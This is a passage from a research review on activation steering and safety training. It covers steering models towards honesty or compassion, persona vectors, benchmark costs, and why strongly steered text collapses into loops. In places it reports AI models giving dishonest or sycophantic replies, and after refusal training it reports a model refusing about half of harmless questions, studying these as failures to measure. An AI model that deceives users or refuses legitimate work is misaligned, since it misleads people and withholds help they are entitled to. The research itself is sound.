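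Both methods start with a classifier trained on activations from honest and dishonest replies. It supplies a direction u, of length 1, and a boundary m. For a token with activations h, the projection p = h · u measures how far the token lies towards honesty. If p is above m, the software does nothing. If p is below m, the methods apply different corrections:

target steering: h′ = h + (s − p)u, where s = μ + ασ

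mirror steering: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)u

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p among honest replies. Target steering moves every token it changes to the same point s. Mirror steering reflects each token across the boundary, so a token close to m barely moves.

An invented example shows how much this matters for text that is neither honest nor dishonest. Let m be 0, μ be 1 and σ be 0.1. For steering towards honesty, the experiments used α = 36 with target steering and α = 4 with mirror steering. This α puts the target, s, at 4.6, far beyond the typical honest reply. A token in a chemistry question might have p = −0.1, slightly on the dishonest side of m. Target steering would move it by 4.7, and mirror steering by 0.8. For a thoroughly dishonest token at p = −1, target steering would move it by 5.6 and mirror steering by 8.

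Neutral text in Llama-3.3-70B often got this large push because the classifier had learned to separate confessions from cover-ups. Exam questions are neither, but the classifier had only two classes, so it had to put them in one. The table shows the results at the strengths the study selected. The model scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. A judge model gave the trait scores, which are out of 100.

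| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad system prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target steering | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Mirror steering stayed within about 3 points of the baseline on MMLU, while target steering with the honesty vector lost 16 points. According to the paper's abstract, both methods preserve general capabilities better than uniform steering, but in this case target steering did worse. This may be because uniform steering shifts all tokens equally and so preserves the differences between them, whereas target steering gives every token it modifies the same projection, which erases any information those differences carried.

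Mirror steering reduced MMLU less than the other methods, but it also restored honesty only to 62, compared with 75 and 77 for the others. With a good system prompt, the model scored 93 on honesty. Comparing MMLU scores alone would therefore make mirror steering look better than it is. Whether 15 points of honesty are worth 13 points of MMLU depends on the use.

On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, target steering towards honesty lowered scores by only about 0.6 points. The damage therefore depends on where neutral text falls relative to the boundary in a particular model, which cannot be predicted from the formula alone. Checking this before steering would take little compute, since it only requires running a few hundred ordinary questions through the model and counting how many tokens fall on the wrong side.

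A further test, on toxicity, shows that a steered model can stay fluent while its answers get worse. Uniform steering at α = 3 made a model with abusive instructions polite again, and a judge rated its replies 90.5 out of 100 for coherence, close to the 93.5 of the well-behaved baseline. But on a general set of everyday instructions, at the same strength, a judge preferred the steered model's answer to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. Both selective methods stayed near 50%, the rate expected if steering does no harm. The steered layers differed slightly between the two tests, but this is unlikely to explain so large a contrast.

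Another approach is to fine-tune the model before steering it. In KL-then-steer, an early attempt from 2024, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues first trained a model so that steering would hardly alter its predictions on harmless prompts, using KL divergence to measure the change. They then steered the fine-tuned model. This makes steering somewhat less convenient, because it requires changing the model's weights before using the vector.

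### The dispute over persona vectors

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination (stating made-up facts). The researchers who introduced them applied them while the model ran and also, less conventionally, during fine-tuning. Some training data instils a bad trait as a side effect. Adding the vector for that trait throughout training makes the weights change less in the same direction, so the trait is weaker once the vector is removed. The researchers call this preventative steering.

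They reported little or no loss in general ability, measured by MMLU. One reader disagreed after seeing MMLU accuracy fall from about 58% to 50%. An 8-point loss would be about the worst that Li and colleagues found, and it is not small for a model that starts 33 points above random guessing.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* suggests that steering's effect on general ability depends on when the steering happens. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 short conversations. Models can't easily distinguish new facts from invented ones, so this training can teach them to state uncertain claims as fact, and the model did hallucinate more afterwards. The researchers then used the hallucination vector in both ways, each at the strength that returned hallucination to its original level, and tested general ability on the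 roughly 1,500 questions in MMLU's validation set.

| | Recall of the new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% | baseline |
| After fine-tuning, no steering | 93% | – |
| Steering while the model runs (α = 2) | 37% | substantial loss |
| Steering during fine-tuning (α = 1.25) | 79% | preserved |

On this evidence, steering during training causes little loss of general ability, but steering at run time causes a larger loss. The researchers also tried preventative steering on medical data that instils no bad traits, to see whether it does harm when it isn't needed. The effect on MMLU scores was negligible.

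Preventative steering left the MMLU score level but lowered recall by 14 points on the facts that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, a loss that would not have shown up with MMLU as the only control. Recently learned facts may be easier to disturb than the older knowledge MMLU tests, which the model has probably seen many times in training. The model may also have kept many of the new facts but become less likely to state them, because steering away from hallucination means steering away from uncertain claims, and a model is probably least sure of the newest facts.

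### SteerScope

The studies so far use different models, tests and steering strengths. Yang and colleagues built a test suite called SteerScope to compare methods under the same conditions. They ran 23 methods on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the methods are forms of activation steering, and the others are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two ways of prompting. They tested each method that has an adjustable strength at between five and 14 settings.

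The suite has 15 measures. One scores how clearly a reply expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects: fluency, relevance to the user's instruction, MMLU, language understanding, easy competition mathematics, following precise formatting rules, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, and the rates of harmful replies and needless refusals. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples the data contains.

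For MMLU, each of 500 concepts has its own 20 questions, so every setting of a method produces 10,000 answers, far more than in the other studies. The score comes from the probabilities of the answer letters. Yang and colleagues convert each of the eleven side effects to a share of its scale and average them, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale.

Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. A-PSR, a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods trained on examples usually had a better trade-off than the methods most safety studies use, which simply compute a direction from activations. No form of activation steering both expressed the concept more strongly and had fewer side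 effects than the better prompting method.

The result doesn't depend much on the equal weighting. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures, and prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the share was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

However, an unbeaten method isn't necessarily the best one. Prompting doesn't beat A-PSR on both counts either, because A-PSR produces a stronger effect. Someone who needs more of a behaviour than a prompt can produce may reasonably accept the side effects of steering. A composite can also hide a severe loss on one test. If a method scored zero on a test where the baseline was perfect, and did no other harm, its composite would be only 0.09.

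SteerScope provides limited evidence about safety because its targets are topics taken from a list of sparse-autoencoder features. The aim is to make the model bring up a topic whether or not it fits the question, so some loss of relevance is built into the task. This isn't the case when the target is honesty. GPT-4o-mini scores the responses for concept expression, relevance and fluency. In an earlier study, its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, which agreed with each other about as closely (0.57).

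#### Gains at low strength

Some weak interventions raised MMLU scores above the baseline. To test whether any small disturbance would raise them, Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on the smaller model, and the gains disappeared or turned into losses. They conclude that the concept being added interacts with the ability being tested.

A simpler explanation is that a score that changes smoothly with steering strength is roughly a straight line close to zero, so if it rises in one direction it must fall in the other. It is still surprising that any gain remains after averaging over many unrelated topics, since their individual effects should cancel. The vectors probably share something besides their topics, perhaps a feature of how the training examples were written. Panickssery and colleagues' table shows a similar imbalance, with six of seven vectors doing more harm when subtracted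 than when added. A researcher who tests only one sign of a vector could easily miss this imbalance.

#### Prompts in other languages

These methods were developed mainly in English, so Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For five of the methods, the table compares the smaller model's scores in English with its average scores across the other four languages. DiffMean adds the difference between two mean activations and is the most similar to the method that Panickssery and Li use, while HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a vector from a description of the concept. All three measures range from 0 to 2.

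| Method | Gain in concept expression: English / others | Loss of relevance: English / others | Loss of fluency: English / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

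For these five methods, the intended effect carried over almost perfectly, but most of the side effects grew, and DiffMean's more than doubled. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and nine lost more fluency. Side effects grew less in the larger model, where DiffMean's loss of fluency rose only from 0.14 to 0.20. For most methods, then, the English side-effect figures don't apply in a language such as Korean, even if steering still works there. Yang and colleagues did not run MMLU in these languages, so whether the steered models also lost more knowledge there is unknown.

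## What happens as steering gets stronger, and why does text end in repeated tokens?

Most of the checks described so far tested a model at only one or two steering strengths. A strength sweep runs the same test at many strengths, from barely noticeable to strong enough to ruin the model's output. Scores usually stay almost flat near zero strength, then fall more and more steeply, and at the highest strengths the model writes little but repeated tokens.

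### Strength sweeps

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered models towards or away from moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. They measured the average length of each model's activations on 10,000 web documents and set the steering strength, ρ, relative to that average. At ρ = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as an average activation. A negative ρ steers away from the concern.

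Eleven models answered the same 2,000 MMLU questions at nine relative steering strengths from −0.4 to 0.4, and the answers were scored by letter. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Unsteered score | Largest loss up to ρ = ±0.2 (points) | Largest loss up to ρ = ±0.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 79.1% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.9% | 0.6 | 2.9 |
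| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.4% | none | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training | 68.9% | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.7% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, before instruction training | 56.4% | 2.3 | 4.7 |

At steering strengths up to 0.2, the range used in the main experiments, no model lost more than 2.25 points. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the losses grew noticeably in three of the 11 models, while the other eight never lost more than 1.25 points. If 10% of answers flipped, a paired test with 2,000 questions could reliably detect a loss of about 2 points, so only the largest of these losses are clearly greater than random variation.

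Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes models more robust to steering, but the choice of layer may explain the difference just as well. They steered the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 3 and the other version at layer 18. For Mistral-7B, the layers were 11 and 31 respectively. The losses are probably smaller than in ordinary use, because the intervention changed only the last token of each prompt. One of the 11 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26% without steering, so its scores could hardly have fallen.

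Relative strength makes models easier to compare, but the damage also depends on the vector's direction. At a relative strength of 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 3.4 points when Yu and colleagues built the vector from ten sparse-autoencoder features, compared with 0.6 points for the ordinary vector.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at eleven steering strengths. The vectors make the model more or less responsive to the circumstances of a moral dilemma, such as whether the person in danger is a relative. These are the model's MMLU scores at seven of the strengths, with the vector for emotional circumstances.

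| α | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.3% | 66.9% |

At positive strengths, the first three units of steering lowered the score by half a point and the next two lowered it by 1.4 points. Across all three vectors, the strongest settings lowered MMLU by 1 to 3 points. HellaSwag also fell at the strongest settings, but with two of the vectors its highest score came at a non-zero strength and was less than a point above the baseline. Sauter and Schirmer take this as a sign that light steering need not harm a model's language. The gains may also be luck, because the best of eleven noisy scores will usually be a little above the baseline even if steering has no effect. Their α isn't comparable with the values in other studies, because they rescale each activation to its original length after adding the vector.

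Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested much stronger steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to narcissism, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance to the question. For most behaviours, the behaviour score rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, but a few, mostly matters of formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

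Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. The steering average is misleadingly low because it includes strengths that nobody would choose. For a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples had their peak effect at higher strengths, and the replies stayed coherent up to higher strengths. A vector made from few examples probably contains more noise, which disrupts the model without contributing to the behaviour.

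### A theory of the curve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive curves like these from a model simple enough to solve exactly. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token's probability depends only on the context's concept and is highest when that concept is the token's own. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly. It stores one activation for each context and converts it into token scores in a single linear step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real text mixes concepts and that few abstract concepts correspond to a fixed list of words.

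Because the last step is linear, adding a steering vector changes each token's score by an amount proportional to α. If p(z) is the probability of token z without steering, its probability with steering is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. It is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and negative for all others.

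Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens are possible and the vector steers towards joy.

| α | "storm" (M = −1) | "glad" (M = 1) | "joyful" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

As steering gets stronger, "glad" first gains probability and then loses it to "joyful", which has the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it. At moderate strengths, probability is spread across many words that suit the concept, but at high strengths nearly all of it is on one token or a few tied ones, whatever the context.

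The target concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve, from 10% to almost 100% in the example. For a concept that contains none of the extreme tokens, the probability goes to zero. (The explanation that follows the theorem has it returning to its unsteered value, but the formula gives zero.)

The theory also explains why the curve is so flat near zero. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, as the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. For small α, steering raises it by approximately

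ΔCE ≈ ½ V α²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model might produce, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible cross-entropy. Any push makes its predictions worse, but only slightly at first, much as the ground is nearly level at the bottom of a valley.

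In theory, steering necessarily worsens the cross-entropy of a perfectly trained model, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues summarize as steering necessarily degrading performance. A real model is not at the exact minimum, so a small amount of steering in the right direction could lower its cross-entropy. Its score on MMLU or HellaSwag can also rise even when cross-entropy gets worse, so the small gains that Sauter and Schirmer observed don't contradict the theory.

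Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on twelve concepts and eleven real models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and it held up fairly well. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest around zero steering, as predicted. As steering got stronger, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The theory fitted steering at early layers less well. MMLU scores also fell as the models were steered more strongly towards "evil".

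The theory predicts that the target concept keeps increasing as steering gets stronger, which seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's sweep, where the behaviour peaked and then faded. Much of the difference comes from the judges' instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so a reply of "joy joy joy" would count as joyful. Bas and Novak had theirs rate how far the whole reply showed the behaviour, and a string of repeated words shows very little of most behaviours. Even the lenient judge's scores sometimes dipped, because at some strengths the most probable token was a dash or a full stop.

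### Why every position favours the same tokens

This theory leaves out normalisation. Real language models rescale each activation to a standard size before each layer processes it, and again before the final prediction, so only the activation's direction matters after rescaling. Adding a large steering vector therefore also shrinks everything else in the activation.

Suppose an activation has length 50, and the steering vector has length 1 and is at right angles to it. Adding the vector at strength α gives a total length of √(50² + α²). The original activation makes up 50/√(50² + α²) of that length, and normalisation preserves this share. Now suppose a second token's activation also has length 50 and is at right angles to both the first activation and the steering vector. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of the two activations after both are steered, which is 0 for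 directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions.

| α | Relative strength | Total length | Share of length from the original part | Similarity of two unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 50.2 | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1 | 70.7 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 10 | 502.5 | 10% | 0.99 |

The shares in a row don't add up to 100% because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem. At α = 50, for example, the original part and the vector each account for 71%.

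At α = 5, the activation is almost unchanged. At α = 500, the original activation makes up only a tenth of the total length, so even the activations of two unrelated tokens point in almost the same direction. The model predicts the next token by comparing the activation's direction with a stored direction for each token in the vocabulary. If the activations at all positions point the same way, the model predicts the same tokens at every position.

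The same failure can produce either repetition or a jumble of related words, depending on how concentrated that prediction is. If one token has a probability of 90%, sampling will produce it in runs that average ten tokens. If the top token has only 30%, the output is a jumble of words from the same short list. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered at α = 200, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for evil included "terror" and "murderous".

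Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a transformer's prediction stops depending on the prompt as α grows without limit, provided that the steering reaches every position. The damage then levels off because the prediction has stopped changing. In their experiments, cross-entropy plateaued in this way.

Steering usually happens near the middle of the model, and at ordinary strengths the later layers may weaken the push, amplify it or turn it in another direction. They also bring in information from other positions, so if the software steers only the reply, the model can still use the unsteered prompt. With a large enough vector, the proof still holds, because normalisation limits how much each later layer can add and the vector outweighs them all.

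The shrinking of the original part cannot explain when collapse begins, because text breaks down long before the vector outweighs the activation. Some of the best evidence comes from an art project, *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026), which had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continue Joseph Conrad's sea story *Typhoon* with only its own output to continue from. One experiment used vectors meant to steer the model away from broken text and towards Conrad's prose. When the model started from broken passages, an AI judge rated 83% of its continuations clean without steering, 78% at a relative strength of 0.05 and only 10% at 0.5. At 0.5, a vector at right angles to the activation still leaves the original part with 89% of the length.

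Strong steering may lead to repeated tokens partly because much of an activation's length carries no information about the text. Suppose an activation has length 50, with a component of length 48 in a direction that all tokens share. The remaining component, which distinguishes one token from another, has length 14 (48² + 14² = 50²). A steering vector at relative strength 0.5 has length 25, nearly twice the length of that remaining component. Later layers would then receive activations unlike any in training, even though the vector is only half as long as the whole activation. Once repetition starts, it also tends to reinforce itself.

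### How repetition feeds on itself

If a model's output contains a phrase three times in a row, a fourth occurrence is a reasonable prediction, and each further repetition strengthens the pattern.

Researchers studied repetitive text in unsteered models years before activation steering became popular, and Lazaridis and colleagues list much of that work. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues showed that models write dull, repetitive text when they always choose the most probable continuation, a problem they called "neural text degeneration". Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that a sentence becomes more probable each time it appears in the context.

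Also in 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a mechanism that could contribute to this repetition. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps the model repeat a long name correctly, but once a text has begun to loop, it also makes the loop more likely to continue.

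Self-reinforcement could help explain why collapse is so abrupt. Suppose that three occurrences of a word in a row are enough to start a loop. If the word has a 2% chance at each position, a reply of 500 tokens contains such a triple about 0.4% of the time. If steering raises the chance to 20%, the figure is about 96%. A tenfold increase in the word's probability turns a rare accident into a near certainty. (The calculation treats positions as independent, which understates the risk, since the second occurrence already makes a third more likely.)

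Wei and colleagues measured how hard it is for a model to recover from broken text, which included stories that had wandered off their subject as well as repetition. They collected stretches of ten consecutive passages from their generated stories, in which anywhere from zero to ten were broken, and had the unsteered model write the next passage. The judge rated 82% of the continuations clean after ten clean passages, but only 28% after ten broken ones.

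They also tried rejecting bad continuations and generating new ones, up to eight times. When at least two of the ten passages were broken, this raised the share of clean continuations by about 15 points. The gain was 19 points if the context had mostly lapsed into a chatbot's voice, but only 5 points if it was mostly incoherent. Incoherent text was the hardest to recover from, as one would expect if repetition reinforces itself.

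Most of this evidence comes from unsteered models. Xu and Olsson studied models running normally, and the loops Lazaridis investigated in Gemma 4 occur without steering. For steered models, researchers have shown that coherence falls as strength rises and that predictions bear little relation to the prompt at extreme strengths. None of the work described here tests whether induction heads cause loops in steered models. A direct test would be to turn off steering once a loop has started and check whether the loop stops. Wei and colleagues came close to this by generating unsteered continuations of broken contexts, some of which came from steered runs, but they pooled the contexts from steered runs with those from unsteered runs.

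Unsteered models loop too, so a loop in a steered model's output doesn't prove that steering caused it. In the main runs of the *Typhoon* project, the judge labeled 50% of passages broken without steering and 65% with ordinary steering. Steering accounts for the 15-point increase, which is less than a quarter of the broken passages in the steered runs.

### Forms of broken text

Degeneration takes several forms, and a method that detects one of them can miss the others entirely.

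| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact loop | A Gemma 4 model repeats one short phrase until it reaches the length limit |
| Collapsed list | Asked for the 88 constellations, Gemma 4 E2B gives "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88 |
| Fragments and nonsense | A continuation of *Typhoon* contains invented words such as "MacWhirlights", from the name of Captain MacWhirr |
| Fluent text that has lost its subject | A ship's officer in the South China Sea trudges through deep snow |

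Simple rules can find the first two forms. The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues wrote for Gemma 4 reports an exact loop if the output ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. It reports a collapsed list if at least four consecutive lines are identical apart from list numbers, capitalization and extra spaces.

To check the detector, people read 81 outputs without knowing which ones it had flagged, and judged 44 of them repetitive. The detector had flagged 36 of those 44, a recall of 82%. It had also flagged five outputs that the readers judged not repetitive, so its precision was 88% (36 of 41). Lazaridis and colleagues chose the sample partly based on the detector's results, so the recall in particular could be different on ordinary output. A stricter detector from another project had a precision of 96% on the same outputs but a recall of 59%.

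All eight misses were long blocks of text that repeated with small variations or exceeded the 40-token limit. A related failure is even harder to catch with rules because no sequence of tokens repeats exactly. At longer length limits, the two larger Gemma 4 models sometimes generated thousands of tokens of self-correction, wrote that they were looping, and started again in slightly different words without reaching an answer.

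Detecting nonsense or text that has lost its subject requires a human or AI reader. Wei and colleagues had an AI judge sort broken passages into three classes: incoherence (repeated words or phrases and garbled language), narrative drift (invented characters and places that don't belong in the story) and assistant behaviour (apologies, comments on the writing and refusals in the middle of a scene). Drift was common with and without steering. Incoherence rose most under ordinary steering, while assistant behaviour appeared almost only in steered runs. A loop detector would catch only some of the incoherence and almost none of the drift or assistant behaviour.

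A judge's instructions should state what kind of text it is grading, since a refusal is a failure in a sea story but may be the right reply to a dangerous request. They should also distinguish intended style from faults. Wei and colleagues told their judge that violent scenes and old-fashioned prose were intended, and that waves and wind naturally recur in a story about a storm.

They also trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's activations instead of its text. Probes are fast but can make strange mistakes. One probe, whose only examples of good text were the model's own clean writing, classified 70% of Conrad's prose as broken. Steering can also make probes unreliable. When Wei and colleagues steered strongly away from degeneration at the middle layers, the probe indicated success while the judge found more and more broken passages in the text. A steering vector and a probe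 built from similar examples correspond to similar directions in the activations, so strong steering can change the probe's output without improving the writing. A detector that uses only the finished text doesn't have this weakness.

### Repetition penalties

Many programs that run language models offer a repetition penalty, which makes every token already in the text less likely to appear again. In the usual version, the software divides such a token's score by the penalty if the score is positive. Suppose a collapsed model gives its top token a score of 12 and the next one 11. With a penalty of 1.2, the top token's score drops to 10 once it has appeared, so the other token now scores higher.

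A repetition penalty removes the visible loop, but the model may be just as damaged. If its predictions no longer depend on the prompt, the penalty doesn't restore that dependence. It only makes the software choose tokens further down the same ranking. The output changes from one repeated word to a string of different words that make no more sense. A loop detector would then show an improvement, and a researcher might conclude that the steering strength was safe.

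Penalties for repeated tokens also do harm, because good writing and correct code repeat many tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues had Gemma 4 E4B write a program in Rust, a language that uses the command "writeln!" to print a line. With a penalty of 1.30, the model started to replace it with commands that don't exist, such as "writable!", and 22 of 30 programs ran to the length limit with steadily worsening syntax. Refusals also came out with wrong words, such as "I cannot help with thus" instead of "I cannot help with that". A penalty of 1.15 did no visible damage to the code, and the 31-billion-parameter model didn't have the problem in the same tests. The Rust test used a single prompt, so these thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

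Wei and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.2 for all the *Typhoon* results. Their examples contain repeated words despite the penalty, and the model would probably have looped more without it. The penalty may also have contributed to the garbled names, because it makes the pieces of a name less likely each time the story mentions the captain.

### Which fails first, fluency or the multiple-choice score?

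A model can lose its fluency before or after its multiple-choice score falls, and the formula for steered probabilities shows why both orders are possible. Under that formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two answer letters changes by

e^(α(M(A) − M(B)))

If steering raises the logits of the answer letters A and B by the same amount, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at any steering strength. When a test compares only those probabilities, the scored answer is therefore the same even if the text the model generates is ruined.

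The opposite happens if the vector favours one letter. If M(B) exceeds M(A) by 0.5, steering at α = 2 multiplies the probability of B relative to A by about 2.7. The model's answer then changes from A to B on every question where A was its top choice but less than 2.7 times as probable as B. Ordinary prose hardly ever depends on the relative probability of two single letters, so the writing could stay fluent while the score dropped. In a real transformer, later layers make the effect less regular, and at extreme strengths both writing and question answering fail. The model then gives the same letter for every question and scores about 25%.

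There are examples of steering lowering MMLU scores before it breaks a model's writing, and of the reverse. When Li and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B, it lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, but incomprehensible replies were rare. Wei and colleagues' model wrote mostly broken text at a relative strength of 0.5, while none of the 11 models that Yu and colleagues tested lost more than 5.2 points on MMLU at 0.4. This second comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and vectors. Wei and colleagues also steered every token of a long reply, while Yu and colleagues steered only one token. Since steering a long reply changes the model's computation hundreds of times, it is not surprising that the writing failed at a similar strength to one that barely affected multiple-choice answers.

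For any given model, the sweeps in this section measured only fluency or only benchmark accuracy, or measured both in ways that are hard to compare. SteerScope recorded both fluency and MMLU at up to 14 settings for each method, so its data could show which usually fails first, at least for the two Gemma models it covers.

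## Does safety training lower general ability, and which tests show it?

Steering affects a model only while the software is adding the vector, but safety training permanently changes the model's weights. In 2021 Askell and colleagues asked whether this makes an aligned model weaker than the raw one, and any such loss became known as the alignment tax. In its 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 to write replies that people rated highly lowered its scores on several public tests, including HellaSwag. OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict text from its original training data.

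*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as the score before training minus the score after, which can also be zero or negative. Their definition is more useful because it doesn't assume that the loss is inevitable, which is disputed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

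### The Safety Tax experiments

The largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers have a particular reason to give these models safety training, because reasoning seems to weaken their refusals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning on thinking mode in Qwen3 models, without changing their weights, raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested.

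In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from an ordinary Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They did this separately with two datasets. In SafeChain, the refusal follows a long chain of thought about why the request is a problem. In DirectRefusal, the whole chain of thought is "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

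They measured ability with AIME24 (30 contest math problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). To measure safety, they sent each model 1,000 harmful requests and had a moderation model judge the replies.

| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
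| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful replies, but the model lost 31 points of accuracy and scored below the original Qwen model on all three tests. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful replies and lowered accuracy by 7 points, though this smaller loss is much less certain. Nearly half of it comes from AIME24, where the model got nine problems right instead of twelve, and the drop on GPQA could be due to chance if one compares only the two averages. The drop of 4.2 points on MATH500 is just large enough to be significant.

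Huang and colleagues repeated the training on two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model, testing ability only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point and reduced its harmful replies from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues describe an apparently unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning, but SafeChain lowered the score of the other model, LIMO, by 8 points without making it safer, as its harmful replies rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

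### Why might a one-line refusal cost so much?

Huang and colleagues conjecture that training may do less damage when the text resembles what the model would have written. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model lost the least ability.

A simpler possibility is that DirectRefusal trains the model to cut its reasoning short. A reasoning model's accuracy depends on its chain of thought, and in each of the 5,000 training examples the chain of thought is one sentence long. The dataset contains no harmless questions, so nothing in it teaches the model to keep its reasoning short only for harmful ones. SafeChain's long examples at least preserve the habit of reasoning before answering.

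*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that safety training lowers general ability. A 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 refused none of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous before it was trained on DirectRefusal, and about half of them afterwards. Many of the refusals repeated a fixed sentence from the training data. A direct check would be to compare the length of the model's reasoning on mathematics problems before and after training, which the paper doesn't report.

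If the model has only stopped using an ability, the ability should be recoverable without retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests testing this by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. If the score recovers, the training suppressed the ability rather than erasing it.

### Can better training avoid the loss?

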